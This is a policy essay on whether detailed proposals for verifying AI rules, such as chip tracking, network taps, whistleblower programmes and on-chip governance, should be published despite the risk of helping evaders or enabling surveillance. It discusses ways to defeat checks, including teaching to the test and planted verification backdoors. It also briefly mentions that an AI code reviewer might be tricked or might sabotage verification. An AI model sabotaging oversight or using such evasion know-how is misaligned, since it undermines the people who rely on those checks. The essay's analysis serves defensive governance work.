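# Should detailed proposals for verifying AI rules be published? The risk of helping evaders

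## What is AI verification, and why might publishing proposals for it do harm?

AI verification means checking whether states and companies follow rules on how they develop and use artificial intelligence. The rules may be in a treaty, a national law or a voluntary pledge. Researchers call the party being checked the prover and the party doing the checking the verifier. These could be an AI company and its regulator, or two rival governments that have made each other a promise. An evader is a state, company or individual that breaks a rule and tries to escape detection. Researchers publish proposals for verification, and the detailed ones could do harm in two ways. A description of how a check works gives an evader some idea of what to avoid, and a government might want to use a tool for watching AI researchers to watch other people.

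Some definitions of verification are broader than others. The Scientific Advisory Board of the United Nations (2025) defines it as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Engineers also use the word for checking that they built their own system correctly. The speaker in the talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* distinguishes this from the case where someone else controls the system and may be trying to convince the verifier of something. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, uses a broader definition. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) defines verification as any method that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules, including measures that prevent violations as well as those that detect them.

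How hard verification is depends on what the other side can hide. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) contrasts a parent checking whether a child has brushed their teeth, which is mostly easy to see, with a government checking on a nuclear-armed rival that deliberately obscures what it does. Harack puts AI near the arms-control end of this range. Companies fear that scrutiny will leak their methods to competitors, and states fear that rivals will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. Yet Harack, Trager and colleagues argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on verification.

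### What a verifier would check, and how

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on international agreements lists three things a verifier would want to know: where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Scher's paper concerns a fourth, what research people are doing.

Chips are the easiest to find because, in Scher's account, they and the data centres that house them are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. It is harder to know what the chips compute. Developers use them both for training, which produces a new model, and for inference, which means running an existing one, and an agreement might forbid only large-scale training. Such rules often apply only above a certain amount of computation or hardware, called a compute threshold. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. Under Article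 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Research is even harder to detect, because testing a new algorithm can take very little hardware. Better algorithms let a developer get a stronger model from the same chips, so a limit on hardware alone would gradually become less effective. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, a MIRI colleague, of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For around half of those innovations, developers had needed less than the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold,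 and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so anyone serious about advancing frontier AI needs more chips, which makes them easier for verifiers to notice. The people with the skills to do it probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough to watch. Watching them may not help for long, though, because AI companies are automating research, and a copied program is much harder to find than a person.

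Most of the methods for checking compliance are old. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, which cannot refuse, although no member has yet demanded one. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Whistleblowers can expose a project that no inspector knew to look for. Scher's model for this is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, track spending on chip rentals and hiring, and cultivate human sources.

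Chip monitoring is newer. Software might infer from a chip's power draw and memory use whether it is training a model, or a verifier might examine the computation itself. The prover wants to keep the computation private, and Harack describes a possible way to allow this. The prover does its work on hardware that generates cryptographic commitments, codes that identify particular data without revealing them. Later the prover takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There, the commitments are used to check that the data came from the original run, the verifier's tests are run on the data, and only the results are released. Harack thinks that "confidential computing", a security feature already available on commercial AI chips, is probably enough to start with for commercial models, but it was not designed to withstand a determined great power.

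### The rules in December 2026

Much of this machinery has no rule to serve yet. The rules that do exist are mostly about what companies must disclose.

European Union regulators already have powers to check AI companies' compliance. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has launched a secure tool for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The Act's rules for high-risk systems have been postponed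 to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the website AI Law Tracker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect on the same day but does not require independent audits until 2028.

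At the federal level, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A Senate bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, but it is only a proposal.

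The federal rule that most needs physical verification is the export control on advanced AI chips, in force since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to be tracked, whether by inspection, company attestation or location signal. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

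An international halt to advanced AI development is further off. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research, but it is a researchers' draft that binds no government. So people are already evading an existing rule on chip locations, while restrictions on AI research have neither a rule in force nor anyone evading it.

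### Scher's catalogue

Scher still writes about research restrictions, because Scher expects governments to want a way to check compliance before they sign any agreement. The paper appeared in June 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. It builds on MIRI's example agreement but leaves open exactly which research an agreement should ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project that is good at security, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources and perhaps strong ideological motives. Scher describes 28 mechanisms to counter them.

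| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of code, full-time auditors, monitoring software on work devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, automated screening of inference |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Security for algorithms and data, limits on the spread of AI systems that can do AI research |

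Scher notes that five of the 28 entries, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the ordinary sense. Most entries are one paragraph long, with a description, a precedent from another field and often a note on what could go wrong. Scher calls them "high-level" and says that several, especially the chip-based ones, need a lot of research before anyone could use them.

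The paper openly describes weaknesses in verification. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be most effective against covert projects, and automated review to work best for organisations that have declared themselves. The hardest problem is a data centre that the verifier does not know exists, since chip-based checks cover only monitored chips. Signed attestations from several employees would be cheap, but Scher thinks them ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Anyone designing a verification regime needs to know about these weaknesses, but the same information might also be useful to an evader.

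### Two risks and a judgement

Scher's paper ends with a four-sentence impact statement, the section where machine-learning authors describe their work's possible effects on society. It names two risks. Someone could turn the mechanisms to harmful ends, and research on verification "could serve as a guide for evaders". Scher judges that the paper's counterfactual impact on both risks, meaning the difference that publishing it makes, is "sufficiently small that it is overwhelmed by the benefit" of more detailed proposals.

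Misuse of verification tools and guidance for evaders are separate risks, caused by different parties. Suppose governments adopt Scher's idea of monitoring software on the work devices of AI researchers. A government with access to the data could use it to find out which researchers criticise its leaders; Scher mentions political repression among the possible misuses. Whoever controls the tool causes this harm, which falls on people who may have broken no rule, and it can happen even when the tool works as intended. Guidance for evaders does harm by helping the party being checked make the tool fail. Harack gives the case of a prover who learns the detailed content of the tests in advance and can then "teach to the test", producing computations that pass while defying the tests' purpose.

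The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or enable someone to do it. He distinguishes several forms, three of which bear on verification. Specific data can be dangerous, as the exact content of a secret test would be. A general idea can be dangerous without any data, because a capable reader will work out the rest. Attention hazards arise even when the facts are already public, because an adversary has many possible approaches to search through, and a publication that picks out the promising ones shortens the search.

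Attention hazards matter for a catalogue like Scher's, which draws heavily on precedent. Most of its contents were already in print, but collecting them may still have done harm. Bostrom doesn't conclude that authors should keep quiet, though. Clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is worth having, and Bostrom explicitly leaves aside how such hazards compare with the benefits of information.

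Scher does make that comparison. Spelled out, the judgement rests on four premises:

1. Detailed proposals for verification do some good, because they make discussion of international agreements more concrete.
2. Someone could misuse the tools that the proposals describe.
3. Evaders could learn from the proposals.
4. The paper adds little to either harm beyond what would have happened without it.

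The sections that follow test each premise, though the premises are hard to separate, as a small example from the chip debate suggests. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one permitted way to check on exported chips. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that inspections have to be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, or the firm will have time to prepare. Rehman published this objection so that Americans would press for a better law, which is the benefit in premise 1. The same objection would also show a smuggler where the bill is weak, unless the smuggler already knew.

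Let B be the benefit of publishing, M the expected harm that publication adds through misappropriation, and E the expected harm it adds by helping evaders. Scher claims that B > M + E. This can hold even if premises 2 and 3 are true and the harms they describe are grave, provided that this one paper makes those harms only slightly more likely. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and the impact statement contains neither a figure nor an argument for it.

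Scher also discounts harms that would have happened anyway, but does not say whether the benefit is discounted in the same way. If someone else would soon have published a similar catalogue, Scher's gives little extra help to either evaders or treaty negotiators.

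## What is gained by publishing verification proposals in detail?

Scher names only one benefit of publishing, which is more concrete discussion of agreements, but there could be others. Outsiders can find errors in a design, engineers can start early on equipment that takes years to develop, and researchers can compare proposals. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from papers that are much more detailed than Scher's catalogue.

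### A concrete design to discuss

Governments that see no way to check a rule may never agree to it. Harack and colleagues compare these governments' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. Towards the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements realistic, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987. A detailed proposal for AI might help similarly by showing negotiators which promises they could check.

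*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, gives the fullest technical design. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it assumes that the state being checked, the "prover", is determined to hide its violations. The verifier has to establish that the prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, that those models have the properties the rules require, that the prover's declarations cover all the work done in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper proposes six largely independent "layers" for doing this.

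| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log what a chip does, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use, for example, to check that declared work adds up to the expected total | Unsolved technical problems |
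| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Expose inconsistencies between staff accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through human, cyber and signals sources | Third parties find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues judge that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. The bottom three layers need little preparation, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the top three until engineers make substantial progress on the problems the paper lists.

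A detailed proposal is useful to a negotiator because most of the verification system doesn't depend on the rule being checked. Whether a treaty limits the size of training runs or requires safety tests before release, the verifier mainly needs to know which models, data and code the prover used, and can then run the relevant tests on them. Two governments could therefore argue about the rule for months without having to redesign the system that checks it.

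Harack and colleagues asked which agreements states could verify. They made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train a large model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
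|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

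The fifth row matters most for rules on AI development. Harack and colleagues think that verifying such rules could be possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme they describe would require states to install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centres and to build another data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks without exposing private data. The last row is also useful because it suggests that negotiators should not make a first agreement depend on detailed control of weapons.

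Other experts are less confident. The Scientific Advisory Board of the United Nations reported in June 2025 that there was no consensus on whether verification built into hardware could work between states. Estimates ran from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that fixing one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Every additional check may expose strategically valuable information, but limiting that exposure leaves some uncertainty about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks. If this is right, better engineering will not be enough. But the essay also illustrates Scher's point about concreteness, since it develops the objection through a specific imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance.

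### Corrections from outsiders

Naci Cankaya, who works with Scher at MIRI, published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* expressly so that readers would correct its design. Cankaya cites Cunningham's law, the internet adage that the best way to get the right answer is to post a wrong one. The draft includes many questions for experts in security, engineering and international policy.

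In the proposed system, network taps record the data passing in and out of the prover's AI servers. As in the scheme Harack describes, the verifier receives only cryptographic commitments, and the prover later submits the original data for checking in a secure facility. Cankaya's verifier checks only a random sample of the records. Data-centre owners could add the system to chips they already have. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

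Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. Suppose the verifier checks n random records, each check is certain to catch a violation if there is one, and all n pass. The verifier can then be 95% confident that the share of bad records is below about 3/n. For 3,000 clean checks, that limit is about 0.1%, whether the data centre handled a million requests that day or a billion.

Readers of the LessWrong version challenged several parts of the design. One objected to re-running the prover's computations. An exact match requires every component to behave identically each time, and the reader expected this to make monitored chips so slow and expensive that honest users would leave along with the cheats. Cankaya replied that identical results are already normal for inference, citing personal tests and the inference code of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The reader conceded the point for inference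 but not for training, so publishing the design helped correct part of the reader's objection.

The same reader's second objection was about false alarms. Cankaya's design relies on deterrence, which requires that the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, be greater than the expected gain from cheating. That works only if an alarm is good evidence of cheating. If the system often flags innocent work, the verifier will learn to dismiss its alarms and could mistake a real violation for a malfunction. Cankaya's draft already listed this as an open question, and the reader could not see what anyone would build to solve it.

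Another commenter pointed out that the design fails if a government can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but treated the problem as out of scope and more political than technical. When asked about training spread across several data centres, Cankaya outlined a rough extension of the design in which the verifier would randomly sample the links between sites.

All this has produced little documented change so far. The current draft, version 0.2, includes thanks to Scher, Mauricio Baker and Jonathan Ng for their comments on version 0.1 but doesn't list what changed as a result. The public comments on version 0.2 led to a critic's concession, an admitted gap and a sketch of an extension. The section "What happened when weaknesses in AI verification were published?" covers a better-documented correction, to the definition of a chip cluster. Even so, discovering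 a false-alarm problem through a blog comment does much less damage than discovering it through a diplomatic crisis.

### An early start on development

If verification takes years to develop, governments need to start work on it before they want an agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is continued algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given capability. Published estimates of the reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

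The time available depends heavily on which rate in that range is right. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If the training time and the type of chip stay the same, 10,000 chips would be enough in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Barnett adds that nobody can currently recognise a point of no return before passing it, and therefore recommends acting early. Mechanisms for monitoring chips still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and to withstand attacks by states.

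Barnett makes a good case for starting development now, but this supports publication only if published designs help engineers to start. There is some evidence that they do. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, the field began with a paper published in 2020, in which researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for work on making AI development verifiable. The first pilots are only now under way. Amodo is building a system that re-runs computations from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded red team, which attacks the system to find flaws, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

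Amodo has an interest in presenting its field as promising. Still, Cankaya's draft shows the link between published designs and engineering. It lists the problems most ready for engineers to take up and notes that Amodo is already working and hiring on several of them. The list of open problems in Baker and colleagues' paper has the same purpose and comes with suggestions for funding, pilot programmes and red-teaming. These firms might have found the same problems without a published list, but a government that kept the designs confidential would first have had to know which small companies to approach.

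### Proposals side by side

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, chosen because they specify concrete measures in substantial detail. If the published proposals had been vaguer, there would have been little to compare.

They sorted the measures by purpose: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure that new chips end up in monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. All eight proposals have measures for the first purpose, but two have none for finding hidden chips. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to become impossible first, as the amount of computation needed for a violation shrinks.

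By one estimate, if nobody is actively hiding them, investigators can find most facilities with at least the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

The figure is rough because it rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also doesn't hold under active concealment, where Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They say this question needs more research. Ownership records provide a partial check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap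 and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

The comparison also showed how far apart the proposals are. Four specify limits on training, and the level above which they would ban runs ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. MIRI's example agreement would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. The smallest facilities that outsiders can be expected to find are more than 600 times larger. This gap matters most for chips sold before an agreement begins, because inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Negotiators would still need to know about the gap before choosing a threshold, and it becomes obvious only when the two figures are compared.

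### Have governments used this work?

There is little public sign that officials have used the published proposals. The clearest case is the United Nations brief of June 2025. Baker, Harack and Scher took part in the expert roundtable behind it, as did Miles Brundage and Robert Trager, who also write in this field. But the brief carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the UN's position, and it commits no government to anything.

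Some government bodies have helped to test the technology. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected the same code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any organisation revealing its data. Lucid Computing's red team also has government funding. These are experiments with components, which nobody has yet used to enforce an agreement between states.

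*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the arrangement, and neither description mentions verification.

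In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. On 24 November, authors from both countries published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation to explore what the two governments could do together and what the limits are.

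The benefit that Scher names is mostly still to come. Researchers are having more concrete conversations about agreements, and some officials have listened, but nobody is publicly known to have used one of these designs in negotiations over AI limits. Governments might be using them in private, and early preparation for a treaty would look much like this.

### Would private briefings do as well?

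An author who worried about evaders could brief officials on a design in confidence, which might well provide much of the benefit of publishing it. Officials can discuss a concrete design whether or not the public has seen it, and people already find many errors in private. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their paper, and Cankaya thanks three people for comments on the first draft, including a colleague and the lead author of the RAND paper. The public comments have not yet led to a documented change in the design.

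Officials may also know things that academics don't. Baker and colleagues list no open problems for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work, partly because their research is unclassified.

Confidential briefings work much less well between rivals. A researcher who briefs Washington may not be allowed to brief Beijing. Each side will want to inspect any equipment that the other installs in its data centres (see "When does secrecy make verification stronger?"), so a design that only one side has seen is a poor basis for a treaty. Publication gives both sides the design at once. It also lets strangers build on the work, which is how Koopmanschap and Barten came to compare eight proposals. An author who relied on briefings could still give one government most of the benefit of a concrete design, and could catch many errors, but would lose most of the comparison and make cooperation between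 rivals harder.

### Would someone else have published the same thing?

Koopmanschap and Barten found substantial overlap between the eight proposals, with most measures being slight variants of the same approach. The papers by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues both came out in July 2025, and Brundage is an author of both. If either team had kept its work private, negotiators would probably still have had most of the same options, but they would have lost that team's analysis of how the options fit together.

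Publishing early has some value even when a similar paper will soon appear. If Barnett is right about the pace of algorithmic progress, an engineering project that starts a year sooner could face a problem several times easier, or dozens of times easier at the fastest estimate. This benefit is a stronger reason to publish pioneering work than to publish another list of known methods.

Scher's catalogue is a partial exception, because few others have worked on verifying restrictions on research. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both. Other researchers would probably have taken longer to produce a similar catalogue, so publishing this one has a greater benefit, but any help it gives evaders is also greater.

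## How could verification tools be turned to harmful ends?

Verifying restrictions on research involves watching people and reading what they write, so many of the tools in Scher's catalogue are easier to abuse than a register of chips. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, "bad actors" could misappropriate the tools and cause political repression, suppression of legitimate research, surveillance overreach and security leakage. Scher adds that well-meaning officials could apply the restrictions badly and damage research that nobody meant to restrict. The paper doesn't match each harm to a tool, but its descriptions of the tools make the matches fairly easy to work out.

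### From the tool to the harm

The monitoring software that inspectors would oversee on researchers' work devices could become a starting point for political repression. Companies already run similar software to stop staff leaking data, but here outsiders would supervise it. Scher suggests analysing the data automatically to protect privacy. But inspectors would still need enough access to verify compliance, and software that records enough to show that someone is designing a training algorithm probably also records whom that person writes to. Scher's intelligence-gathering measures go further and include interviews with people close to the researchers.

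The government most likely to abuse interviews with researchers is their own. As one safeguard against misconduct, Scher proposes that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interviews. That would help when the interviewers are hostile foreigners, but it would also put a dissident in a room with the officials they have most reason to fear.

Screening AI conversations could lead to surveillance overreach. In Scher's version, automated classifiers examine everything users type, everything the model produces and every tool it uses, looking for restricted research. AI companies already screen conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be only slightly difficult. It would probably not be much harder for a government that controls the list to add a protest movement or a banned religion, or to order a company to do so. Because running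 a model takes relatively few chips, Scher thinks the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. A screening system that worked well for a treaty would therefore leave people few places to talk to an AI unobserved.

Honest operators could overreach too. Suppose the monitored chips handle a billion conversations a day, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000. Human reviewers would have 100,000 harmless conversations to read every day, even though the designers had promised to involve humans only when necessary.

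Limits built into chips could suppress legitimate research. Scher considers restricting chips to models that cannot do forbidden research. Since nobody can reliably show that a model lacks this ability, Scher thinks the problem favours an allowlist, under which chips run only approved models. A university with a new model would then have to wait for approval, even if the model was harmless. Officials might delay approval to suppress research in a field, and established AI companies might lobby them to delay it for competitors. Ansari (2026) warns of both dangers in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms.

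Scher's idea of reviewing research before publication could have a similar effect. One of its precedents is the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications on national security grounds. Scher also notes that an agreement might restrict research that endangers the verification system, such as methods for training a model across scattered computers. If such a rule were loosely worded, an official could ban a paper for revealing that the monitoring software had a flaw or that someone was abusing it.

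A government could use chip limits against a whole country. In some proposals, each chip needs a cryptographic licence that an authority renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops without it. Ansari points out that this would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over infrastructure that other countries depend on. They could withhold licences in a trade dispute unrelated to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, cannot shut down a member's reactors remotely. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a scheme in detail.

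Almost any of these tools could leak sensitive information, because they collect what AI companies most want to hide, including code, training data and records of experiments. A foreign intelligence service, a competitor or an inspector might steal it. To limit the exposure, Scher suggests having an AI review the code and report only the findings relevant to compliance. Inspectors would then have to trust the reviewing AI, and Scher notes that a user might trick it or that it might try to sabotage verification.

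### Why whistleblower channels are harder to abuse

Scher describes whistleblowing as minimally invasive, with little risk that anyone will co-opt it. A whistleblower channel collects only what insiders decide to report. Nobody has to record the work of thousands of innocent people to catch one guilty project, so there is no store of that data to steal or search for other purposes. A government that wanted to use the channel against dissidents would have to find employees willing to inform on them.

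A large reward for informers could attract false reports. A government could also try to identify the people who use a whistleblowing channel, so Scher recommends anonymity, protection from retaliation and, in some cases, asylum for the whistleblower's family. But these abuses take more effort than changing the list of subjects a classifier looks for.

In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme of this type to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The proposal to track the chips themselves has faced more difficulty, partly because of the dispute described below.

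### When rivals build the tools together

Two governments that distrust each other's verification equipment could develop it jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of AI safety work and rates verification research as one of the two less challenging for such cooperation. A verifier mostly confirms claims the prover has already made, so the research is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. For example, working out how to prove the amount of computation used in a training run doesn't teach either side to train better models.

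Even so, inspectors may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the claim. Someone counting the chips in a data centre may also see what other hardware is there, where it is vulnerable and which security systems protect it. Designing a monitor for a chip can also require deep knowledge of the chip. Bucknall and colleagues suggest the Open Skies Treaty as a model for limiting what inspectors see. Its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host country may inspect the aircraft before the flight. An AI equivalent would be a device that both sides had examined and that could reveal only the agreed information. Some designs would also not depend on the particular chip, so their makers would need to know less about it.

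The other danger is what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor". A government that helps to design a verification tool could secretly build in a flaw, then use it to appear compliant while breaking the rules. The other government could be worse off than if it had no tool, because it would trust the false result. Misappropriation and evasion overlap here, since a party to the agreement corrupts the tool to escape detection.

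Ansari considers flaws planted during chip design, packaging or manufacture the more serious threat from states. One such flaw can spread through a whole production run, whereas physically altering chips one at a time is slow and expensive even for a great power.

Bucknall and colleagues propose developing verification technology in the open, with public source code and large bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). Publication would therefore reduce the risk that one government plants a flaw in a joint design to deceive the other. If the two governments kept the design to themselves, only the engineers of the government being deceived would be in a position to find the flaw.

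### Would a check inside a chip be a backdoor?

On-chip governance means building a monitoring function into the chip, which might track its location or examine its computations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) discusses a version that would look for malicious uses of AI. Ball sees an advantage for developers of freely downloadable models, who cannot monitor their users and would no longer be expected to. But it would put at least a "government-mandated security vulnerability" in every frontier AI chip. At worst, the government could watch everything that anyone computed on those chips.

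Ball's precedent is an American legal requirement that telecommunications companies make wiretapping possible for the police. According to Ball, this mandated access at least partly enabled a Chinese infiltration of American networks, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024. Ball also expects some users to respond to on-chip monitoring by moving to an underground market, which would undermine the monitoring.

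Supporters of chip tracking reply that a check can be limited to a chip's approximate location. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that "ping-based" location verification protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. That would show that a chip sold to a data centre in Texas had not ended up in Shanghai, and it would reveal nothing about what the chip was computing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

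The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that even a location requirement would create new vulnerabilities in the chips. This is possible, since any function that responds to outside signals gives an attacker something to probe. But a narrow location check exposes far less than the content monitoring Ball has in mind.

Privacy is harder to protect when the verifier wants to know what the chip is doing. Confidential computing could let a developer prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model or the data. But Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly defeated SGX, Intel's version of the technology for ordinary processors. Ansari also argues that every privacy-preserving design involves some trade-off between privacy and the strength of verification.

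Such designs help even less with the problem of an off-switch. Whoever controlled the switch, or stole control of it, could shut down other people's computers even if it collected no data. The backdoor objection is therefore strong against off-switches and content monitoring, and much weaker against a check that reveals only a chip's approximate location.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

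In 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling chips with hidden functions of this kind. The chip in question, the H20, was designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions, and the US government had recently lifted a ban on selling it. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks. Nvidia replied that its chips gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

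The Chinese regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act. The Chinese state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), mentioned Senator Tom Cotton's version of the bill in its report.

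The statement names no expert or paper, so there is no evidence tying it to a particular publication. American researchers had written about the subject, however. Ansari cites a 2024 paper in which Brass and Aarne concluded that software-based location checks would be feasible and fairly cheap in the near future, and that Nvidia's H100 already had security features that could support them. If the regulator had work like this in mind, it treated an argument about what Nvidia could build as evidence of what Nvidia had already developed.

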